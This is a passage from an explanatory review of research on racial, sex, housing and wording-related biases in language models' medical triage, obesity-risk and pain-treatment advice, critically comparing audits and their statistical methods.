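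| How the researchers asked | Answers within the accepted range, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's words, one of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

Allowing free answers did not resolve the under-triage, although OpenAI's objection might suggest that it would. But every free answer that counted as under-triage had recommended care the same day, which the scorers had to place in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further check or symptom pointed that way. In a real conversation, a follow-up question could have settled whether the patient needed to go. Part of the 50% therefore results from assigning conditional answers to one of four categories.

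The retest does not change the racial comparison, because its main experiment used only the white male variant with no obstacle or misleading remark. A single run of that variant also shows little. In the original data, ChatGPT Health sent this patient to the emergency department for asthma described by symptoms alone, but it under-triaged the other 15 variants of the same vignette, including three in which the patient was also a white man.

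In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the symptoms-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, using all 16 variants of each. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied most when the message contained a misleading remark.

Newer models may make fewer errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8% and 22%. The questions differ from those put to ChatGPT Health, so the figures do not measure progress directly.

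A chatbot that makes errors equally often for all groups could still harm some groups more than others. Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solidarity or Segregation?* that people with a regular doctor have someone who may catch a chatbot's mistake, while people without access to care often do not. They present this as a plausible risk but do not measure it. If they are right, comparing the advice given to different groups would not fully show who is harmed.

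### Childhood obesity

Parents may ask chatbots about a child's long-term risk of illness as well as emergencies. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, say about obesity in 10-year-olds. The researchers entered 78 English prompts three times each on every chatbot's public website, which gave 1,638 answers.

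Most prompts described two children who differed in one respect, such as race, household income or whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and stated that all other conditions were equal. For each of six areas, including diet, sleep and genetics, the researchers asked which child had the higher risk, first with two healthy children and then with two who shared a risk factor, such as too little sleep. They took the majority answer from the three runs.

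When a risk factor was present, the models picked the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. They picked the Hispanic child over the white child in 33 of 42 and the Black child over the white child in 29 of 42. Unlike the other models, ChatGPT rated the Black and white children as equal in all six areas. The models did not agree on whether to pick the Asian child or the white child.

The models' answers were least stable when they chose between an urban and a rural child. Giving both children the same risk factor changed the answer in 22 of 42 decisions, compared with 8 of 42 when the children differed in income. Wang and colleagues report that Western models tended to pick the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, but Alibaba's Qwen picked the rural child in all six areas. Their count of eight comparisons on which all seven models agreed is also unreliable, because they also report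 that ChatGPT answered differently on one of the eight.

It is debatable how much of this is bias. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children than white children in the United States, and poverty is a well-established risk factor. A model given no other information about two children could reasonably use those rates. But in the prompt, all other conditions were equal. If race matters mainly because it is associated with differences in income, food and neighbourhood, holding those constant should remove most of the difference in rates, and "equal" is the better answer. The prompt doesn't specify which conditions are held constant, so the models may have interpreted it either way.

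The scoring of a second set of prompts shows the same difficulty. These prompts described a child without mentioning any group, and physicians gave an answer a point if it said that risk differs by sex, race, income or place. None of ChatGPT's answers earned that point. The study therefore gives a model a lower score for leaving out group differences in one part, but treats mentioning them as possible bias in the other.

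The physicians checked whether advice on diet and daily life took account of families who do not eat a Western diet. Claude's answers did so 72% of the time, Grok's 39%, Qwen's 6%, and the other four models' never did. Advice that suits only some families can disadvantage the rest even when the chatbot has no information about the user. The comparisons between two children are further from ordinary use, because a parent normally asks about one child. They show which associations a model holds, but not whether a Black child's mother gets worse advice.

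### Triage of children in the emergency department

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a standard counterfactual test. The researchers used records of 352 visits to a paediatric emergency department to test ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Each model rated the child's urgency on the five-level scale common in American emergency departments. The researchers then added one phrase about the child's background and asked again. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar details.

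The researchers also ran the test set five times to measure how much each model's answers varied when the input stayed the same. Most models gave identical answers every time, but one did so for only 3.7% of the cases, so the researchers excluded it.

Adding a phrase about race or language changed 19% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model. Larger size and medical training did not reduce the effect: the phrase changed 40% of the answers from MedGemma-27B-IT, a Google model for medicine, and 53% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

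These rates do not measure unequal treatment directly, because the baseline had no label at all. The word "White" also changed answers. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B show why it is better to compare two labels with each other:

| Phrase added to the child's record | Rated less urgent than before | Rated more urgent than before |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
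| English speaker | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The model rated 37 of the 352 children as less urgent when they were labeled Black, and 31 when they were labeled white. Housing had a much larger effect. Mentioning a stable home lowered the urgency rating for many children, while mentioning homelessness raised it, in the same direction that Omar and colleagues found for homeless patients. Children described as having a stable home were therefore at greater risk of under-triage than those described as homeless.

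One possible reason is that the model reacts to any reassuring language. It also lowered the urgency for 16% of children after a phrase about a safe home and for 18% after one about a good understanding of the condition. A phrase about danger at home made it rate 33% of children as more urgent. Aljohani and colleagues accept that some of these details can matter clinically, and a nurse who suspects abuse may have good reason to have the child seen sooner.

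A version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its answers 5% of the time across all the phrases, compared with 16% for the original. When the added phrase described an active seizure, it raised the urgency rating of every child, which shows that it had not simply learned to ignore added information.

Every patient in this audit was a child, so it cannot show whether models triage children worse than adults. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared the accuracy of two older chatbots with that of nurses on 1,505 children at an Istanbul hospital. The study took a paediatric specialist's rating as correct. By that standard, ChatGPT-4o under-triaged 15% of the children, Grok 3 17% and the nurses 35%. The chatbots received a tidy summary with measured vital signs, which a parent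 at home could rarely supply.

### When people describe their own symptoms

Existing tests of triage tools with real patients provide almost no evidence about bias in language models. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for such studies up to November 2025 and found four that met their criteria. All four tested older tools that follow fixed rules. None compared accuracy between social groups, although three recorded the patients' age or sex.

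Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people. Each participant read a medical scenario and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who talked with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

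The models' medical knowledge was the same in both conditions, so much of the loss arose in the conversation. Users left out symptoms, and some did not follow correct advice. The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The three models are also old. But the experiment identifies a source of unequal advice that counterfactual tests miss because they keep the symptoms and wording the same. Real patients differ in what they think to mention and how they describe it, so a chatbot that ignored every demographic label could still serve some of them worse.

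## Pain treatment: audits that disagree

No blood test or scan measures pain, so doctors judge it from what patients report and how they behave. Reviews cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* report that in American medicine, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than white patients in emergency departments, after surgery and in cancer care. The evidence on sex is less consistent, but in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

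Racial gaps in pain treatment persist among people with cancer. *Racial variation in pain medication prescriptions*, from the US palliative care organisation CAPC, describes research on more than 100,000 people with breast, prostate or pancreatic cancer. Minority patients with breast or prostate cancer waited longer for pain medication, and Asian patients received fewer strong opioids. AJMC's *Data Reveal Racial Disparities in Oncology Pain Prescribing* (2026) reports that white patients had the shortest median wait in the breast cancer group, at 65 days.

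The 2016 study of false beliefs, from which Omiye and colleagues took some of their questions, points to one cause. According to *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race in AI*, 222 medical students and junior doctors rated the pain of one Black and one white patient from 0 to 10, then judged 15 statements about race and biology, most of them false. Half of the white trainees endorsed false beliefs, and those trainees rated the Black patient's pain lower.

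A language model trained on text from this system might also rate minority patients' pain lower and advise weaker drugs. The first test of this was Q-Pain, a 2021 set of clinician-written cases in which the model must say whether a patient should get an opioid and at what dose. The answers from GPT-2 and GPT-3 differed significantly by the patient's race and gender. But both models predate the post-training that produces today's assistants, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn such differences from text.

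Later results were more reassuring. In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases, presenting each case with every combination of race and sex. Neither attribute affected the pain ratings or opioid advice. Two larger audits have since reached apparently contradictory conclusions.

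### One thousand cases with 33 labels

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reported large disparities. The team, which also ran the test of 1,000 emergency cases, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 vignettes about cancer pain and 500 about other acute pain, and two physicians checked them. Each vignette had 34 versions. One used only the word "patient", and the other 33 added a label for race, income, housing, gender identity, sexual orientation or a combination of these. Ten models answered ten questions about every version, giving 3.4 million answers in total.

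The models scored the pain, chose one of eight treatments ranging from no medication to high-dose opioids, and rated the patient in several ways. The researchers combined three of the ratings:

risk score = (addiction risk + drug-seeking risk + (10 − compliance)) / 3.

Pain scores were almost identical across groups. Without a label, the models recommended opioids in 38% of the non-cancer cases and 80% of the cancer cases. With labels, the rates ranged from 36% to 41% for non-cancer cases and from 77% to 85% for cancer cases. The table compares some of the non-cancer results with those for the unlabelled patient.

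| Label | Odds ratio for an opioid | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless, no race stated | 1.64 | +1.45 |
| Homeless and Black | 1.73 | +1.19 |
| Homeless and white | 1.61 | +1.40 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | 1.31 | +0.04 |
| Low income | 0.78 | +0.51 |

The gaps look larger as odds ratios than as percentages. The models recommended opioids for 41.0% of Black homeless patients and 37.7% of unlabelled patients, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.15. As with ChatGPT Health, the published odds ratio depends mostly on the vignettes that got mixed answers.

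Omar and colleagues conclude that Black patients "consistently" received more opioids than white ones. In their table, though, housing affected the risk score far more than race did. Homelessness raised the score by 1.45, while a label for a Black man raised it by 0.07 and the label "white" lowered it by 0.09. Race had a clearer effect on whether the models attributed some of a patient's pain to psychological stress. They did so for 49% of unlabelled non-cancer patients but only 39% of white ones.

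The models rated homeless patients as more likely to misuse drugs, yet recommended opioids for them more often. They also rated low-income patients as riskier but recommended opioids for them less often. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to stereotypes, which is plausible for homelessness but less convincing for income, because middle-income patients had an even lower odds ratio for opioid recommendations (0.72) than low-income patients.

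### Seventeen models, labels and names

Young and Matthews, a separate team from Young, Enichen and colleagues, ran the second audit in November 2026. They presented each case with eight identities, covering every combination of four races and two sexes, and compared each with a white man who had the same condition. Study 1 tested four open models on six cases. Study 2 tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on the same six cases. Most configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

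In a pilot, the six cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. Copied ratings can't show whether a model is biased, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing. Every vignette in the first audit included the patient's own rating, so the equal pain scores in that audit may reflect copying and are poor evidence that the models assess pain fairly.

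One set of prompts stated race and sex outright, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". Another used only a name, such as Lakisha Washington. In Study 1, each group had two names, because a model may react to something about one name that has nothing to do with race. For example, when given names, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all of this difference, which could be mistaken for a bias against white men, came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than those of the second white man, Todd Walsh. The Q-Pain cases used ten names per group.

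The researchers also paired answers by random seed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a seed is the number that determines those random choices. If the Black and white versions of a case share a seed, chance tends to affect both answers in the same way, so less of the difference between them is noise. When explicit labels gave the patient's identity, changing it altered Gemma 3's decision on strong opioids 5.7% of the time with the same seed and 19.3% of the time with different seeds. Pairing made no difference in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including all those with reasoning switched on.

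Equivalence tests help to distinguish a true absence of difference from a lack of statistical power. The researcher sets a margin for differences too small to matter, which in this audit was 1 point on the ten-point pain scale and 10 percentage points for opioid decisions. If the entire 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, the difference counts as equivalent to zero. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each end of the margin, and each has a 5% error rate.)

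A difference can pass this test and still be statistically significant. Beam, an open model from Reflection AI, rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than white men's, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.27. The difference is probably real, but it is too small to matter clinically. The opioid decisions in Study 1 were neither significantly different nor equivalent. Their intervals included gaps of about 20 percentage points, so those results are inconclusive.

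None of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but 672 of them used only six cases. With six cases, the test's smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 3.1%, so these comparisons had practically no chance of being significant after correction. The audit's evidence therefore comes mainly from the other 714 comparisons, which used Q-Pain. They are strong evidence that any differences in pain ratings were small, because 237 of 238 were equivalent to zero even within a quarter of a point.

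The results on opioids are less precise. Most differences on Q-Pain were equivalent to zero within 10 points. With a 5-point margin, only 170 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero for whether the model offered an opioid, and 118 of 238 for whether it chose the high dose. Six differences, four in pain ratings and two in opioid offers, remained significant after a milder correction applied within a single configuration. All six came from explicit labels and went in the opposite direction to the human disparity. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

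The choice of model affected the dose much more than the patient's identity did. With explicit labels, the white male reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of Gemma 3's responses and 93% of those from Meta's Llama 3.2, while the largest gap between identities within any configuration was under 10 percentage points. Running the same Gemma model through another provider, at higher numerical precision, raised its high-dose rate by 25 points. A hospital that audits one configuration cannot assume the result holds for another.

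The cases limit what the audit can show about opioids. In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the clinician's reference answer was to offer the low dose, and 9 of the 17 configurations tested on them offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time. In those configurations, other groups could not be offered one much more often. The cases also cannot show whether models wrongly refuse opioids to some groups when the right answer varies. Neither study was preregistered, and the researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of Study 1.

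The models also had to answer in fixed fields with one sentence of explanation, which may have concealed bias that longer answers would reveal. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 sometimes cited different risk factors or reordered its reasoning when only the patient's pronouns changed, even though its diagnosis stayed the same. However, the study compared only answers to prompts with different pronouns. Two answers to an identical prompt would also differ somewhat, so the similarity scores do not show how much of the change the pronouns caused.

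### The noise floor

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model changes its decision when the prompt stays the same. They gave 16 synthetic cases to a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked through each case in steps and made six yes-or-no decisions. They ran each case ten times and compared every pair of runs. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. This rate, the noise floor, was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a category that includes opioids. Averaged over all six decisions, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

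Suppose a model advises caution with controlled drugs in 5% of runs for a white patient and 15% for a Black patient with the same condition. If a prompt produces that advice with probability p, two runs of the prompt will differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Runs compared | Share that disagree |
|---|---|
| White patient, two runs | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| Black patient, two runs | 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% |
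| Average of these two noise floors | 17.5% |
| One run for each patient | 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5% |

The average floor is close to the measured 17.9%. An auditor who compared this floor with the flip rate of 18.5% might conclude that race had no effect, although the model flags the Black patient three times as often. The two rates are close because a real difference adds only its square to the expected flip rate. Here the difference is 0.10, so it adds 0.01, or one percentage point.

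Counting the flips in each direction reveals the bias. In about 14% of pairs, only the Black patient gets the warning, and in about 4%, only the white patient does. A flip rate near the noise floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness. In the second audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the prompt did. The equivalence tests are better evidence because they take direction into account.

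A high flip rate is just as hard to interpret on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers from six models changed. Some models in the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues gave inconsistent answers more often than that, and others far less often. The added phrase also gave an age, 45 by default, even when the case was about a newborn, which may have changed some answers.

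Auditors can reduce the noise but may not be able to remove it. A model's temperature setting controls how random its wording is. Setting it to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but answers from a model reached through a commercial service still disagreed 2.3% of the time. If a chatbot normally runs at a higher temperature, a test at zero measures a different system from the one patients use.

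### How the cue and the question affect the result

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice of cue. The researchers sent GPT-5.2 and two small open models 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, pay or the law. In a typical health prompt, a user asks whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. The researchers signalled race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. For each prompt, they measured how much adding the cue changed the answer.

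When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only 0.66, so the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. A correlation doesn't show a gap that is the same size on every prompt, so the average answers also need to be compared. Names and earlier conversations generally produced little or no average gap between Black and white users, while labels and dialect often produced one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users.

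*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that very explicit cues produced stronger bias than implicit ones. Young and Matthews's pain results fit this pattern, since the small shift in favour of Black patients was weaker with names than with labels. An audit that uses only labels may therefore exaggerate how differently a model would treat patients whose race had to be inferred. If it uses only names, it may not show how the model responds to a medical record that states race.

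The form of the question can also affect the answer. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* had Chinese models rate their agreement with statements about patients instead of choosing a treatment. Ratings for statements about pain treatment were slightly higher when the patient was male, averaging 4.25 compared with 4.12 in one case. The difference was statistically significant but small, and rating a statement is a different task from prescribing a drug.

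Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of the question changes the bias that models show. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests. They did not show the reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

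Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race was 0.049. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the data do not establish that order mattered more than race. When applications were identical except for hobbies or for names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equally. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Tests this obvious reveal little about how a model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

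### What could explain the disagreement between the two audits

Newer models probably don't explain the disagreement. The second audit included Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, which Meta released before the first audit appeared, and neither showed a racial difference that remained after correction. GPT-4 also showed none in the 2024 test on real cases. Omar, who led the first audit, argued in an online comment that the failures his team finds are "remarkably stable across model generations", though their size changes. He gave no figures for pain treatment.

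The choice of patient labels explains much more of the disagreement. The first audit found its largest differences for homelessness and income, and the second tested neither. On race, both found at most a small shift towards more opioids for Black patients. The second audit also included no questions about addiction or drug-seeking, so it could not have detected the higher risk scores that the first found for homeless patients, and its results for race and sex do not contradict them.

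The audits also used different comparison patients. The first compared each group with an unlabelled patient, so part of any difference it found may come from adding any label at all, as in the triage test with children. The second compared each group with a white man identified by a label or a name.

Differences between the cases probably also contribute to the disagreement. In the first audit's non-cancer cases, models recommended opioids a little over a third of the time, so a label could easily move the rate up or down. Many models in the second audit offered opioids to nearly everyone.

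Different statistical methods explain some of the remaining disagreement. For each label, the first audit pooled 5,000 answers about non-cancer pain, enough to make a gap of three percentage points statistically significant. The second examined each configuration separately, with 150 paired answers per comparison on Q-Pain, and treated opioid differences of less than 10 points as unimportant. A three-point gap could therefore count as a disparity in the first audit and as equivalent to zero in the second. Random variation is unlikely to explain the first audit's main results, because it largely cancels out over thousands of answers.

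Rerunning the second audit with labels for homelessness and income, on cases where the right treatment varies, would test these explanations. The test would still be very different from a patient's conversation with a chatbot. Both audits used a clinician's questions about a patient described in the third person, and the models could not ask questions in return. Someone at home with back pain would also be more likely to ask about ibuprofen than about a dose of intravenous hydromorphone.

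## How a patient writes: tone, spelling and signs of gender

People who type their symptoms into a chatbot seldom mention their race or sex, but their writing gives some indication of both. Sex, ethnicity, age and place of origin all influence word choice, though only on average. A language model learns these patterns in training because they help it predict text. If a post reads like a teenager's, for example, certain words become more likely to come next. The model can therefore pick up signs of identity without being instructed to.

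A patient's wording can change a model's medical advice in two ways. Suppose a patient writes that she thinks she may have some chest pain. The model may link this hedging to women and give the advice it has learned to associate with them. Or it may not guess the writer's gender at all, but treat the pain as milder because she sounds unsure. If women hedge more than men, they get different advice in both cases. Removing every sign of gender from the message would not help if the model reacts to the hedging itself.

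### Nine changes to the same message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that were meant to leave the medical content unchanged. Swapping the patient's gender tested how models treat women, and removing it represented non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns. Uncertain wording, such as "maybe" and "I think", imitated patients with health anxiety. Colourful wording, such as exclamations and "really", imitated patients with a dramatic manner. The other five changes were mechanical: typos, stray spaces, all capitals, all lower case, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. Typos and stray spaces represented people who are less skilled with technology or have limited English.

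The messages came from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts on a Reddit forum for medical questions. The researchers had left out conditions tied to one sex. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each model wrote a free answer three times, and Llama 3 then extracted a yes or no to three questions:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient see a clinician in person?
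- Does the patient need a test, scan, referral or other medical resource?

The researchers subtracted the noise floor from each result. The table gives the remaining effect on the self-care question, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Answers that changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
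| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a reliable clinician's answer, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it. The paper's summary row gives averages of 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points, but the plain averages of these rows are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6.

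Only about half of the extra changes were towards self-care, the shift the paper emphasises. With uncertain wording, 3.0 of the 9.8 points were changes to self-care, so the other 6.8 must have been changes away from it. This fits the researchers' remark that overall accuracy did not change. The shift towards less care is clearer on the question of whether to see a clinician. On average, changes away from a visit rose by 3.8 points while changes of any kind rose by 2.8, so changes towards a visit must have become rarer.

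A repeat with the temperature set to zero is hard to interpret because the appendix describes the baseline rate of change as 0% but lists it as 24%. In that repeat, the gender swap had a larger effect than colourful wording.

### Women, men and guessed gender

Most of the nine changes to the text altered the models' advice on whether to see a clinician more often for women than for men. The models also wrongly stopped recommending a visit more often for women. With stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Several changes altered self-care advice more often for men, yet the models wrongly told a larger share of women to stay at home.

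The men and women in this comparison were different patients with different complaints. Some of the gap may therefore come from the complaints, which a counterfactual test would have held constant.

The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between patients whom a model took for women and those it took for men. But even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so many of the patients taken for women were men. The gaps therefore don't show that women still get worse advice when their gender is hidden.

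The result shows that a model's advice varies with its guess about the patient's gender, but the guess may not cause the difference. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were women. It may have guessed "woman" when a complaint sounded mild, and then given advice that suited a mild complaint.

### The test in conversation

The conversation test used 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology, with GPT-4 playing the patient, and measured whether the model reached the right diagnosis. Altering the text lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points when the model, acting as the doctor, could ask several questions. The drop was almost as large, 7.5 points, when the model simply read the written case, although Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem. Gaps between men and women that appeared with the original text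 tended to persist.

This test left out uncertain and colourful wording, the tone changes that had the largest effect on self-care advice, because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. The other seven changes had similar effects in the longer conversations, with losses between 6.5 and 9.1 points. This similarity suggests general fragility more than a reaction to a particular kind of patient, which is close to the researchers' own interpretation.

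### Physicians and models on the same altered text

Doctors may also react to how a patient writes, so Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Their benchmark, published in September, has 6,232 scenarios made from 1,954 cases, each in its original form and in up to four altered versions (gender swapped, gender removed, colourful wording and uncertain wording). Five models gave 226,191 responses. Ten physicians gave 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios, with three physicians for each scenario. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

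The questions were again about self-care, a visit and medical resources, but the models had to answer yes or no. The correct answer was the majority view of the three physicians who read the original version. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases and the physicians scored 90.5%. The physicians had an advantage, since each one's vote helped decide the correct answer.

Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. This drop can't be subtracted from its 91.7% score, because the tone changes covered only two of the four sources, the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages. The physicians also did worse on these. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three questions.

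| | Reddit, original | Reddit, colourful | Cancer, original | Cancer, colourful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 89.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 83.3% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 85.6% | 87.2% |

GPT-4o's performance fell about twice as much as the physicians', while Llama's fell about as much as theirs. Tone probably doesn't explain all of the physicians' drop, because those who read the colourful versions had not voted on the correct answers to those cases, an advantage their colleagues had on the originals.

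A rewrite might also accidentally change the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the change. Averaged over all four changes, accuracy on these cases fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is a poor comparison because the researchers had chosen cases where the physicians' advice was stable. The result is still good evidence that some models change their advice when most physicians would not.

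MedGemma's stability is little reason to prefer it, because the model scored 74.2% on the original cases, while always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% or more.

This benchmark shows little evidence of a general bias against women. Most differences in accuracy between female and male patients were not statistically significant. The main exception was MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate for women when judging whether they needed a visit. A gap of 5.5 points remained after the gender swap, when the text presented those women as men. The researchers therefore call the gap a consistent female disadvantage, but if the stated gender had caused it, the swap should have reversed it. The women's medical complaints are a more likely explanation.

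### Too much self-care or too much care?

*The Medium is the Message* warns that models send too many patients home, while *Sense and Sensitivity* finds that most models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do. A third study from the group, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), helps reconcile these findings. It tested four models and 36 medical students on 800 clinical texts.

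| | *The Medium is the Message* | *MedPerturb* | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Free answer to the patient, later reduced to yes or no | Yes or no to each question | Yes or no to all three questions |
| Comparison | The model's own answer to the original message; clinicians' answers for errors | Medical students | Majority of three physicians |
| Models | GPT-4, Llama 3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med 20B | GPT-4, Llama 3 (two sizes), Palmyra-Med 70B | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma |
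| Main finding on care | Altered wording makes some patients lose advice to seek care | Models recommend far less self-care than students | Most models recommend more unnecessary care than physicians |

The studies differ mainly in that *The Medium is the Message* measures how a model's advice changes, while *Sense and Sensitivity* measures how much care it recommends overall. Suppose physicians would send 80 of 100 patients to a clinic and a model would send 95. If colourful wording reduces the model's figure to 90, it still recommends more visits than the physicians, but five patients are no longer told to go, and some of them may have needed to.

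The form of the question probably matters too. *MedPerturb* tested nearly the same models as *The Medium is the Message*, but when the models had to answer yes or no, they almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or another resource. Newer models therefore cannot fully explain the excess care in *Sense and Sensitivity*. The reference group matters less, since models recommended more care than both students and physicians did.

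In *Sense and Sensitivity*, less certain wording led models to recommend more care in some individual cases and less in others. When a patient with stomach pain sounded less certain, all five models began to recommend a test or other resource that the physicians thought unnecessary. When a cancer patient who had trouble swallowing sounded less certain, four of the five stopped recommending both a visit and a test, although the physicians still wanted both.

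*MedPerturb* also reports that models are less stable than people when gender or style changes, but its measure is unsuited to models that nearly always give the same answer. It uses mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the altered text:

MI = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where a is the original answer, b is the new one, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. Imagine a model that recommends self-care for the same 2 patients out of 100 both times. It never changes an answer, but its score is only 0.10. A student who recommends self-care for 40 patients each time but changes 10 answers, five in each direction, scores 0.35. The student looks more stable despite being less so. The accuracy figures in *Sense and Sensitivity* are better evidence that wording affects some models more than doctors.

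When the students read an AI-written summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original case, they recommended over 30% more self-care and 20% fewer tests and other resources. The models' overall recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, which would matter if a doctor relied on a chatbot's account of a patient.

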